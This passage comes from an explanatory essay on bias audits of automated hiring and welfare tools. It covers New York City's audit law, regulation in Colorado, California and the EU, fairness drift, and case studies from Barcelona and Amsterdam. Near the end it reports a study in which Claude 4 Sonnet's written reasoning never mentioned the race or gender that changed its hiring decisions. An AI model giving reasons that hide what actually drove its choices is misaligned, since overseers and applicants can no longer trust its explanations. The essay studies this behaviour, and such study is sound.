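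In return, the employer may use the tool for another year. The employer is not protected from discrimination claims, because federal, state and city discrimination laws still apply in full.

### Why silence proves nothing

In autumn 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers for audits, spending up to half an hour on each. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) reports that they found 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants. Only 11 employers had published both.

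The study can't show that the roughly 95% of employers without an audit on their websites were breaking the law. Such an employer might not use this kind of tool, might have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or might be withholding an unfavourable audit. Outsiders can therefore count only the employers that comply, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

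The sample was mostly employers that hire Cornell graduates, and the students didn't apply for jobs, so they couldn't see notices that employers send only to applicants. One employer also told the researchers that it no longer used the tools for jobs in New York, and Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found others that avoided them even though the city wasn't enforcing the law. Whether applicants benefit depends on how fairly people make the decisions instead, and no law requires employers to publish that.

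### How selective publication flatters the tools

The audits that Wright and colleagues found were very favourable, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Yet auditors told the same research group in interviews that many, if not most, tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule. Several said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8 before the study began, although it may have done so because it had stopped using the tool.

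Suppose 100 employers commission audits, and 60 of the audits include a ratio below 0.8 while the other 40 are clean. If employers publish 80% of the clean audits and 10% of the others, the public sees 32 clean audits and six with a low ratio. About 84% of the published audits are clean, compared with 40% of all the audits. A job seeker would get the wrong idea of the market even if every published number were correct.

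A larger study, based on a count of published audits rather than auditors' impressions, suggests that employers do publish some bad news. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent more than a year collecting every published audit they could find. By November 2024 they had 116, in 44 reports from 31 organisations, and 53% of the audits included at least one ratio below 0.8.

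This study and the earlier one, which found nine low ratios in 386, counted different things, so their results don't necessarily conflict. A full audit can include 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race and 14 for combinations. If each had a 2.3% chance of falling below 0.8, independently of the others, about 42% of audits would include at least one low ratio. Many of the groups are also small, so some low ratios will be due to chance. It would therefore be wrong to conclude from the larger study that half the tools discriminate, or from the smaller one that almost none do.

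### What the published audits leave out

Missing data make many of the ratios uncertain. In 83% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected, the auditor lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and in several audits this information was missing for most applicants.

The city's own example of a CV-screening tool shows how much this can matter. The tool selects 170 of 390 Black applicants and 412 of 797 white applicants, a ratio of 0.84. A note below the table adds that another 250 people of unknown race or sex are not in the calculation. Gerchick and colleagues calculate the limits on a group's selection rate by supposing that everyone with missing information belongs to it:

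selected / (applicants + unknown) ≤ true rate ≤ (selected + unknown) / (applicants + unknown)

The selection rate for Black applicants could be anywhere from 170/640 (27%) to 420/640 (66%). Dividing by the white selection rate gives an impact ratio between 0.51 and 1.27. That range assumes all 250 people are Black, which is very unlikely. If they have the same racial mix as everyone else, about 38 are Black, and the ratio could still be as low as 0.77. Under the first assumption, 70% of the published ratios could be below 0.8, and under the second, 28% could be. These figures are upper limits, not estimates of how many ratios really are below 0.8.

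About 16% of the reports used test data. In at least one case the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function, and in another every group had the same selection rate. Random scores favour no group except by chance, so readers can't learn anything about the tool from them.

Even when the data are real, a reader often can't tell whose they are. Several employers, including JetBlue, Pfizer and Citizens, published reports on HireVue tools with so many identical results that Gerchick and colleagues concluded the results probably came from the same analyses. This could be legitimate under the city's rules on pooling data. But an applicant who finds an audit on JetBlue's website could reasonably expect it to describe how the tool treats people who apply to JetBlue.

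Some companies made broad claims on this basis. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", though the published version didn't report how many applicants were in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this auditor said a tool had failed.

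### The auditors' experience

Some of these faults arise because the law puts the duty on the employer while the vendor usually holds the data. For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other practitioners, who described vendors that resisted sharing data and confidentiality agreements that prevented it. One auditor had to be "kind of aggressive" with a vendor to get the records. The same auditor said the sampling guidance was so thin that someone acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results".

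Clients also lacked demographic records. Some had never collected applicants' race or sex and believed that this made bias impossible. One assumed that half its applicants were women because half the population is. The city forbids auditors to guess people's demographics, but interviewees said the practice continued. Interviewees also disagreed about what an independent auditor may do. Some thought auditors could usefully advise clients on how to fix their tools, while others thought auditors should only assess them. For some early audits, employers used another of their own departments, which considered itself independent enough.

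The audits also had benefits. The auditor who had struggled with the vendor said clients went through something like the stages of grief, from "we must have given you the wrong data" to acceptance. Auditors said that some companies documented their systems for the first time, or began to discuss who should have a say in how they use AI. Wright and colleagues think the law is most likely to do good by making employers measure their tools and consider whether they need them. An employer can get that benefit even from a flawed audit, but only if someone at the company takes the result seriously.

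### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller's staff tested the city's complaints hotline and found that 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached the right department. That department had found one problem when it reviewed the published audits of 32 companies, but the Comptroller reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems.

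Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, explain that the 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published audits, compiled by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. The department was therefore checking the most open employers, since an employer that had hidden a bad audit or never commissioned one wouldn't have been on either list.

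The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It agreed to 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better handling of complaints and closer reviews of audits. But it declined to create a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about, or to investigate why it received so few complaints. Applicants are unlikely to complain about a tool they don't know an employer is using. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting Group, which sells these audits and so has an interest in stricter enforcement, but their account of the main findings matches DLA Piper's.

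### California: testing as evidence

California doesn't require employers to audit their tools, but under state Civil Rights Council regulations in force since October 2025, a court can consider bias testing when an applicant claims that an automated system discriminated. The court can look at whether the employer tested for bias, how good, recent and broad the testing was, what it found and what the employer did about it. A lack of testing is relevant too, so avoiding tests may not help the employer.

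An employer could present an impact ratio of 0.95 from two-year-old pooled data as evidence, but the applicant's lawyer could ask how many of the records came from the job in question. An employer that found a problem and fixed it might be in a better position than one with a clean result from a superficial audit. The weakness of this approach is that nobody knows in advance how much credit a test will earn, so a small employer may pay for an audit and discover years later that a court gives it little weight.

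### Colorado: a presumption that never took effect

Colorado's legislature tried to offer more certainty. Its 2024 AI Act would have required companies to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by "high-risk" systems, including those used in hiring and lending. The law would have presumed that a company using such a system had taken reasonable care if it ran a risk management programme, assessed the system's impact every year, notified the people affected and met the Act's other requirements.

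That presumption would have been weaker than immunity, because the state's attorney general could have rebutted it with evidence that the company had been careless. But a company would have gained it by following a procedure, without having to show that its system treated people fairly. A company that carried out a poor assessment on time might have started in the same position as one that had investigated thoroughly, and the attorney general would have had to prove that it had been careless.

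Nobody found out how this would work. Elon Musk's xAI challenged the Act in court with support from the US Justice Department, and a federal magistrate judge blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux*. On 14 May, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement. It drops the risk programmes, the impact assessments and the duty of reasonable care (Morrison Foerster, 2026), and the presumption ended with that duty.

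Colorado's new law relies mainly on disclosure. Companies have to tell people when they use automated tools in important decisions, and explain any unfavourable decision afterwards. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, as ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* reports. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that xAI's lawsuit could delay it.

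Holland & Knight (2026) notes that the law voids contract clauses that protect a party from the cost of its own discriminatory use of these tools. An employer that uses a tool in a discriminatory way therefore can't rely on a vendor's promise to cover that cost, however good the vendor's audit looked. Companies may still want evidence of careful testing. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) predicts that businesses will adopt recognised AI governance standards to demonstrate reasonable care, but the state no longer promises them any specific benefit for doing so.

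### The European Union: permission to sell

The EU AI Act treats most hiring software as high-risk. Before selling it, the provider, usually the developer, must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. These include examining the data used to build and test the system for biases that could lead to discrimination, and taking steps to prevent or reduce them. For hiring tools, the provider carries out the assessment itself, with no outside auditor. In return, it can put the CE mark on the product and sell it throughout the EU.

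Like New York's law, the Act doesn't set a maximum difference between groups. A provider that follows official technical standards can be presumed to meet the requirements they cover, so much will depend on what those standards require on bias. Classifying a system as high-risk under the Act doesn't make its use lawful under other EU laws, and a rejected applicant can still bring a discrimination claim.

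The Act differs from New York's law in what it requires after the assessment. The provider must collect and analyse information about the system's performance throughout its life, and the employer must monitor the system and report serious problems. The system needs a new conformity assessment if the provider changes it substantially. These duties would have applied to hiring tools from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them until December 2027. Until then, nobody can say how thoroughly providers will assess themselves.

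### The federal retreat

In the United States, a good impact ratio is valuable partly because applicants can challenge a bad one under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act. An applicant can bring a disparate-impact claim, which alleges that a hiring practice causes adverse impact without a sufficient reason. The applicant first has to show the adverse impact. The employer can respond that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. The applicant can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refused to adopt. An audit like New York's is relevant to whether a tool causes adverse impact, but it doesn't help an employer prove that the tool measures anything useful.

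In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority, and later that year the EEOC moved to close its pending disparate-impact charges. The Justice Department's 2026 opinion against the Uniform Guidelines and the EEOC's proposal to rescind them went further, because they targeted the source of the four-fifths rule.

An employer now has less to fear from the federal government for publishing a ratio of 0.7, so it gains less by publishing 0.9. But Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and an executive order can't repeal it. States such as California also have their own laws. Applicants can still sue, though it will be harder without federal investigators, who can demand records that a rejected applicant never sees.

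An employer also has to be careful how it responds to an audit. In 2003 the city of New Haven, Connecticut, gave its firefighters a promotion exam, then threw out the results because white candidates had done much better than Black candidates and it feared a disparate-impact claim. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that discarding the results was itself racial discrimination, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost such a claim. The Court distinguished this from designing a fair test before anyone takes it. Employers therefore have a legal reason to look for bias before using a tool, when they can change it without taking a result away from anyone.

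In *Mobley v. Workday*, the most closely watched case about hiring software, the court has not yet decided how much a clean bias test is worth as a defence. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he was rejected for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software. A federal judge in California ruled in 2024 that Workday could be liable as an agent of those employers, and in 2025 let the age discrimination claim proceed on behalf of other applicants over 40. If vendors can be liable themselves, the audits they use to sell their products could also become evidence in lawsuits against them.

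### The safe-harbour dilemma

A safe harbour is a rule that protects an organisation from liability if it meets certain conditions. Wright and colleagues think the lack of one helps explain why so few New York employers published audits. Without one, a lawyer might reasonably advise a client that breaking the city's law is less risky than publishing evidence for a discrimination claim.

Suppose an audit finds a ratio of 0.7, and the employer estimates that publishing it would add a 5% chance of a lawsuit costing $2 million. Publishing then has an expected cost of $100,000. If the employer doesn't publish, the city can fine it up to $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year for one continuing violation. Not publishing is cheaper unless the chance of paying the full fine is above about 18%. The fine could be higher, because the law doesn't specify whether each applicant counts as a separate violation,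 but the city's enforcement record gives the employer little reason to expect a fine.

The employer could avoid the problem by never commissioning the audit, but it would then know less and still be at risk, since an applicant who sues may be able to obtain the hiring records and calculate the ratio. It could instead have lawyers oversee the testing, so that legal privilege may keep the results confidential. DLA Piper recommends a privileged review of existing audits for this reason. The employer can then find and fix problems, but the public learns nothing, and the employer may have to disclose the results if it later cites the testing in its defence.

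Legal protection in return for an audit would remove much of the reason for secrecy. It could also lead employers to do only what earns the protection. If the law had protected any tool with pooled impact ratios above 0.8, it would have protected pymetrics' clients, even though *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6% of the positions it could test. Applicants for those positions would have lost their claims. Vendors would also have more reason to search for a favourable sample or measure.

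The size of this danger depends on what the protection covers. If a rule only prevented a court from using the test itself as evidence, applicants could still prove discrimination in other ways. A rule that blocked the claim altogether would take away that chance, so it would need to require a much more demanding test.

US lending law has a limited version of the first kind. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that tests itself for discrimination can keep the results out of a lawsuit, but only if it takes appropriate corrective action when it finds a likely violation. The lender gains nothing by finding no problem, so it has little reason to choose an easy test. But this protection covers only tests that produce new information, such as sending people to pose as borrowers and comparing how staff treat them. If a lender calculates approval rates from its existing loan files, much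 as a hiring auditor calculates an impact ratio, the results aren't protected.

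## How fairness changes after the test

New York City lets an employer rely on a bias audit for a year, but a tool can start to treat groups differently the week after the audit. Researchers call this fairness drift, a change over time in the differences a system produces between groups. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (2022), which is about medical software, raises the question of when fairness drift should make a hospital pause a tool. A result can also mislead without drift if the test didn't resemble real use and so missed a gap that was there from the first day.

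### Different people

A tool's selection rate for a group depends partly on who applies. As before, b is the share of the group's applicants who are suited to the job, and t and f are the shares of suited and unsuited applicants the tool selects:

selection rate = t × b + f × (1 − b)

Suppose a tool selects 80% of suited applicants and 20% of unsuited ones, among both men and women. At the time of the audit, half of each group is suited, so the tool selects 50% of each and the impact ratio is 1.0. The employer then advertises more widely to women. Many more women apply, but only a quarter of them are suited. The tool now selects 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 35% of women and still selects 50% of men, so the ratio falls to 0.70.

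Nobody has changed the tool, and a woman suited to the job is as likely to be selected as before. If the number of women applying rose from 200 to 600, the number selected would have risen from 100 to 210. The lower ratio is a reason to investigate, but in this case women haven't lost anything.

*Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) proves that some fairness measures stay exactly the same when the share of suited people in each group changes, while equal selection rates may not last. The proof assumes that the software's input data for suited people in each group follows the same pattern as before, and likewise for unsuited people. This assumption can fail when an organisation moves a tool to a new place. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) examined a model that predicts who has public health insurance. Researchers trained it on census data from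 Nebraska and applied it to Louisiana, where its accuracy fell sharply for some subgroups. Demographic differences could explain this.

### Changed thresholds

An employer that receives more applications than it expected may raise the score needed for an interview. Suppose men's and women's scores both follow a bell curve with the same spread, and women's average is a fifth of a standard deviation lower. If the cut-off is the average man's score, 50% of men and 42% of women pass, a ratio of 0.84. If the employer raises the cut-off by one standard deviation, 15.9% of men and 11.5% of women pass, and the ratio is 0.73. If it raises the cut-off by two standard deviations instead, the ratio is 0.61.

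The scores are the same in all three cases, but only the first satisfies the four-fifths rule. An auditor who knows which cut-offs the employer might use can report the ratio at each, but few employers can say in advance how many people will apply.

### New software versions

Many hiring tools now rely on another company's language model, and that company can replace the model with a newer one. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 language models pairs of invented candidates who were identical except for their names. Each model answered yes or no to a phone interview for each candidate in 24,024 pairs. GPT-3.5-turbo, released by OpenAI in 2023, answered yes for candidates with distinctively white names 2.12 percentage points more often than for those with distinctively Black names. GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, favoured the Black names by 0.61 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from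 March 2026, had no significant gap.

An audit of a tool built on the first of these models would have misled an employer about the same tool built on the second. The gaps are small, though, since 2.12 points is a difference of about 21 phone interviews when each group submits 1,000 applications. Gao and colleagues conclude that bias reversed direction between generations, but only one of their models dates from before 2024, so the evidence that versions differ is stronger than the evidence for a general reversal.

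A company can update its model before an outside investigation of it is finished. In 2020 the lender Upstart agreed to let a civil rights law firm investigate its model for racial discrimination. Black, Naidu and colleagues (2023) recount in *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* that the investigators found a legally relevant gap between Black and white applicants, then tried different combinations of variables until they found a less discriminatory model that was somewhat less accurate. Upstart had updated its own model before they finished.

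Updates can also reduce a gap, as Corsight hoped when it changed the facial recognition software that Essex Police uses. The best evidence on the effects of updates comes from medicine. *Emerging algorithmic bias* (2025) followed models that predict whether a patient will die, develop pneumonia or return to hospital within 30 days of surgery. The researchers trained the models on 2013 data from US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals and checked them every quarter from 2014 to 2023, comparing patients by race and sex. The data covered 1,739,666 operations.

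The gaps between groups changed over time, both in the original models and in versions that the researchers kept updating. When the gaps were stable, an update could widen them, narrow them or leave them unchanged. When the gaps were already changing, an update sometimes restored fairness and sometimes made it worse. The updates affected overall performance more than fairness, which is unsurprising because the researchers updated the models to maintain performance for all patients together.

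An update can lower a model's overall error rate while widening the gap between groups. Suppose a model is wrong for 20% of patients in both a majority group, which makes up 90% of patients, and a minority group. After an update, it is wrong for 16% of the majority and 26% of the minority. The overall error rate has fallen to 0.9 × 16% + 0.1 × 26% = 17%, so a hospital that checks only the overall rate would see an improvement and miss the new gap.

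### Changed data

A model can also get worse for one group because the information it receives has changed. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* describes a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital. When researchers moved it from one hospital to another, its accuracy fell significantly for a subgroup of patients. They traced part of the problem to an error in extracting one variable from the records. After they corrected the error, the differences between the two hospitals' patients no longer significantly reduced the model's accuracy.

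Some of the problem may have remained, but the case is a good reason to find the cause before choosing a remedy, because retraining the model would have taught it to work around faulty data. Employers can cause similar errors without changing the software. If a new application form makes "years of experience" optional and the tool reads a blank as zero, applicants who leave it blank will score lower, and some groups may leave it blank more often than others.

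### Staff who follow or override the tool unevenly

Most tools only advise a person, whose decisions can introduce a gap that the tool's recommendations don't have. Suppose a tool recommends 60 of 200 men and 60 of 200 women. Managers accept every recommendation, but they also give a second chance to 20% of the men it rejected and 5% of the women. As a result, 88 men and 67 women go forward, so the women's rate is 0.76 times the men's. Managers could also reduce a gap this way. Their habits may change after the audit, for example if they become busier and stop reading the rejected applications.

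To measure this, an organisation has to record what the tool recommended, what the person decided and, preferably, why. Barcelona's employment agency recorded too little of this.

### Five years in Barcelona

Barcelona Activa, the city's economic development agency, finds candidates for local employers with the help of a commercial search platform called TalentClue. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, analysed about 497,000 entries from September 2017 to September 2022, each of which pairs a candidate with a vacancy. The audit divides the process into seven stages:

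1. An employer sends in a vacancy.
2. The agency assigns it to an analyst.
3. The analyst turns the requirements into filters and keywords.
4. The analyst searches TalentClue.
5. TalentClue returns matching profiles.
6. The analyst chooses a shortlist.
7. The employer interviews and hires.

Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, which is a ratio of about 0.93 and not a statistically significant difference. Even this result is less solid than it looks, because the agency doesn't systematically collect employers' decisions. The shortlists, which the agency does control, were less even:

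| Type of vacancy | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| Salary €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

Women did as well as men for low-paid and part-time work, but worse for better-paid and full-time work. They were also matched to vacancies with lower minimum salaries, €16,492 on average against €17,639 for men, and the difference persisted in 15 of 20 sectors. The gap between women and men in shortlisting was largest among people aged 46 to 55, where 10.4% of women and 13.3% of men reached a shortlist.

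Other results are less certain. Non-binary candidates reached a shortlist 3.51% of the time, against 11.89% for men, but they had only 285 entries, about ten of which succeeded. The data contained nobody aged 55 or over, although that age group makes up 15.6% of the city's labour force. The agency may have failed to reach older people, or someone may have removed them from the data.

#### Why the gap shrank

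The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to less than 1.3 by 2022. Galdón-Clavell found no record of anyone retraining the software or trying to fix the problem. Drift can therefore reduce a gap, so an old audit can overstate a system's unfairness as well as understate it.

Part of this improvement came from a fall in the overall shortlisting rate, from about 18% to about 9% over the same period. The rate probably fell because more people were competing for each vacancy. If equal numbers of men and women were in the pool, their rates in 2017 would have been roughly 21% and 15%, a ratio of 0.69. Had that ratio stayed the same while the overall rate halved, the gap would still have shrunk to about 3.3 points. It shrank to 1.3 points, so the ratio improved too, to about 0.87. Galdón-Clavell couldn't tell whether the agency had become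 fairer or the mix of candidates and vacancies had changed.

The mid-salary ratio of 0.786 is a single figure for all five years. If the yearly ratio followed the general trend, it was well below 0.8 at the start and above it by the end, so 0.786 may not describe the agency in any one year.

An audit like New York's would probably have found a problem, though Galdón-Clavell argues that it would have looked at overall hiring and found nothing wrong. New York's auditors measure selection by the tool, and an auditor who examined shortlisting in 2017 would have found a large gap. The argument for examining each stage and each type of vacancy doesn't depend on the comparison with New York.

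#### What the auditors couldn't see

TalentClue told neither the agency nor the auditors how it matches and ranks candidates, or whether it had ever tested for bias. It let analysts filter candidates by sex and age, but nobody recorded whether they did. Analysts also kept no record of their keywords or their reasons for leaving people out. The gaps could have come from the platform, the analysts or the candidates, and the audit can't separate these causes.

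The data also lacked candidates' qualifications and experience. Better-educated candidates were about 40% less likely than high-school graduates to be shortlisted, perhaps because many vacancies were for entry-level jobs. Most of the better-educated candidates were women, which could explain some of the gap by sex. The paper also reports that 24% of records lack gender, which is hard to reconcile with its count of more than 240,000 entries each for men and women.

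Galdón-Clavell recommends that organisations evaluate their systems continuously, with help from independent providers. That would benefit the author's audit firm, Eticas. The European Union funded the research on the condition that it cover only bias and fairness.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can send the application to investigators, who may ask for bank statements or visit the applicant's home. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, software that would take over the first screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of the cases it investigated.

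The city let Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, examine the software in detail. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so officials ran the journalists' tests themselves and returned the totals. Lighthouse worked with the Dutch newspaper Trouw and MIT Technology Review, whose account is available from the Pulitzer Center as *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

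#### The test and the correction

Smart Check calculated a risk score from 15 pieces of information about an applicant, including assets and previous benefits but not gender, nationality or age. The city trained it on about 3,400 past investigations. The city chose to measure fairness by the share of all applicants in a group whom the software wrongly flagged, because a needless investigation burdens the person investigated.

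In 2022 the city ran the model on a year of recent applications and had experts re-examine the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The original model wrongly flagged 17.7% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch ones. It was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also checked its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, the opposite of the model's bias.

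Data scientists then retrained the model. Among past applicants who had deserved investigation, they gave less weight to those with a non-Western nationality and more to those with a Western one. Among applicants who hadn't deserved it, they did the reverse. In a new test, the gap by nationality almost disappeared, but the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew.

The test result then became a reason to go ahead. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, told the journalists, "Because it was fair … we could continue the process." The city's *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register lists the bias analysis as an advantage of the new approach. According to the entry, the model "treats different groups more equally than it does now" on almost all sensitive characteristics. The entry still contained that sentence in September 2025, two years after the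 pilot, and listed the status as "out of use".

The Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and advocates, did not think a bias test could settle the matter. In March 2022 it had told the city to stop because the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights. Its members thought screening every applicant was disproportionate when, by their figure, only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

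#### The pilot

For a few months in 2023, the city used Smart Check on nearly 1,600 live applications. It flagged more people for investigation than the city had expected, and was barely better than caseworkers at choosing applications that warranted it. The bias had also reversed. Smart Check was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

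Lighthouse Reports has a good explanation for the excess of flags. More than half of the past cases used for training had deserved investigation, but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Suppose a model flags 70% of problem applications and 30% of sound ones. If half of 1,000 applications have a problem, it flags 350 correctly and 150 wrongly. If only 70 do, it flags 49 correctly and 279 wrongly. The city could have reduced flags by raising the threshold.

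The reversed bias is harder to explain. Applicants may have differed from the people in the training data, and what counted as worth investigating was partly a matter of opinion. The bias may also have been partly due to chance. If the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, a difference of 22% would be statistically significant only if the model wrongly flagged at least 18% of the men. That rate is possible, since the original model wrongly flagged 14% to 18% of applicants depending on nationality, but the result for women is not conclusive.

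In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot without waiting for proof of bias. De Koning said officials could not "definitely" say that the software wasn't discriminating, and some of them wanted another year to improve it. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the city shelved the project in autumn 2024. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte, which had approved the project.

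Caseworkers went back to screening applicants, although the city's own analysis had found them to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called this "a decision to go back to the analog process", with its own biases. Stopping the software was reasonable, because it had also failed to do its main job, but stopping it didn't make the screening fair.

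The journalists' evidence has limits. They depended on the city to run their tests honestly, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results. Lighthouse Reports and MIT Technology Review also disagree about whether caseworkers screened the same applications during the pilot, which affects how well anyone can compare the caseworkers with the software.

### Language models in realistic settings

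Developers often test language models for bias with short, artificial questions. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) checked whether such tests predict how models behave in realistic tasks. In one short test, the model had to identify which person a pronoun referred to in a sentence about a physician and a secretary. The realistic tasks were to write bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary customers, and exercises for people learning English. Both the short tests and the realistic tasks measured whether a model linked certain jobs with men or women.

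The middle of three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 model was the least biased on every short test. The researchers then compared the three sizes on three measures in each of the three realistic tasks. The middle one was the least biased in two of these nine comparisons, while picking a size at random would identify the least biased one in three on average. Results in one realistic task also didn't predict results in another. The study covered only one kind of bias and seven models that are now very old, so it is better evidence against trusting short tests by default than about any current model.

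Karvonen and Marks (2025) made a similar comparison for hiring in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. In the simple version, they told a model not to discriminate and asked it to decide from a CV whether to interview the candidate. Changing the name to suggest a different race or gender made almost no difference. They then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps of up to 12 percentage points in interview rates appeared, always favouring Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

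The gaps were hard to predict. When given a description of Meta's culture and limited to yes-or-no answers, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash all had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points. The gaps disappeared when the researchers asked for reasons first, but returned when they told the models to accept only the top 10%. In 63 cases where Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's race or gender, its written reasoning never mentioned either, so reading it didn't reveal the bias.

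An employer could therefore test a model, find no bias, and then introduce bias by adding a paragraph about the company to the prompt. Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that their test left out detailed job descriptions, which can also affect the results. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested models that anyone can download and found that the wording of a job advert strongly affects their bias. Inclusive language led some models to favour non-white candidates, while language about cultural fit led some to penalise them. A recruiter who rewrites an advert may therefore change how the tool treats applicants.

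#### Current models

*Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues, 2026) tested two recent OpenAI models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, and two cheaper models that give scores without writing text, JEV and Laya. The models scored 572 CVs for 11 occupations. The researchers added names or explicit statements of gender, ethnicity or origin to the CVs to see whether the scores changed.

Neither OpenAI model's scores changed significantly. JEV's did, but by at most 0.37 points out of 100. This doesn't show that JEV is more biased than the OpenAI models, because a small bias is easier to detect in a model that gives nearly the same answer every time. When Ul Haq and colleagues ran each model seven times on the same CVs, the five-person shortlists from GPT-6 Luna differed from its average shortlist by about 30%, or one and a half people out of five. The figure was 18% for GPT-6.1 Sol and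 3% for JEV. They warn that the OpenAI models' results do "not imply absence of bias".

These results also mean that an auditor who runs GPT-6 Luna once has tested only one of the many shortlists it could have produced. An applicant may be left off a shortlist from a different run.

### What a pilot adds to a realistic test

One reply is that organisations should design better tests. An employer could test the current version of the software with its own adverts, the cut-offs it expects to use and recent applicants' CVs, and run each CV several times. Such a test would have caught many of the problems described above. Karvonen and Marks found the bias that simple tests had missed, and they did so without a live system or any real decisions.

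A test can show that a model prefers some names to others before the model rejects any applicant. Hilde Weerts, a researcher quoted in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* (2026), therefore goes too far when she says that "you can only really determine discrimination once it has already occurred", though she is right that the full effect on real people is only visible later.

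Even a realistic test relies on guesses about who will apply and how staff will behave. Amsterdam used real, recent applications and had experts check the flags, which is more than most organisations do, but the results of its pilot still differed from those of the test. A pilot replaces some of these guesses with observations, because it includes the people who actually apply, the data as they arrive, and staff who have other work to do. It can also expose a badly chosen threshold within weeks.

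The disadvantage is that mistakes affect real people. An organisation can avoid much of this harm by first running the tool on live applications without showing staff the output. It learns how the tool treats current applicants, though not how staff would respond to the output. If that goes well, the organisation can let staff use the tool for a limited number of decisions, after deciding what result would make it stop.

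A pilot also has to be large enough. Showing that an even-handed tool's impact ratio is above 0.8 can take about 1,000 people in each group, as calculated earlier, and Amsterdam's pilot had fewer than 1,600 people in total. And a pilot that runs from April to July can't show how a tool will treat people who apply in December or what the next software update will do.

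## Using bias detection to monitor systems in use

Because applicants, staff and software can all change after a pilot, someone has to keep measuring. Bias detection may be better suited to this job than to deciding whether to introduce a system. The argument goes:

1. A detected disparity is strong evidence of a problem.
2. A clean result is weak evidence that there is no problem.
3. Deployment needs evidence that there is no problem, while monitoring needs only evidence that there is one.
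4. Bias detection is therefore better suited to monitoring systems than to licensing their deployment.

Some researchers expect more from audits. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) says they should "establish formal assurance that algorithms are legal, ethical, and safe", though the audits it describes include a review of an organisation's procedures and records as well as a test.

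The difference between a detected disparity and a clean result comes mostly from statistical power. Take the earlier tool that selects 50% of white applicants and 38% of Black applicants. Suppose that before the test, an auditor thinks it equally likely that the tool has this gap or has none:

| People in the test | Power | Chance of a gap after a significant result | Chance of no gap after a clean result |
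|---|---|---|---|
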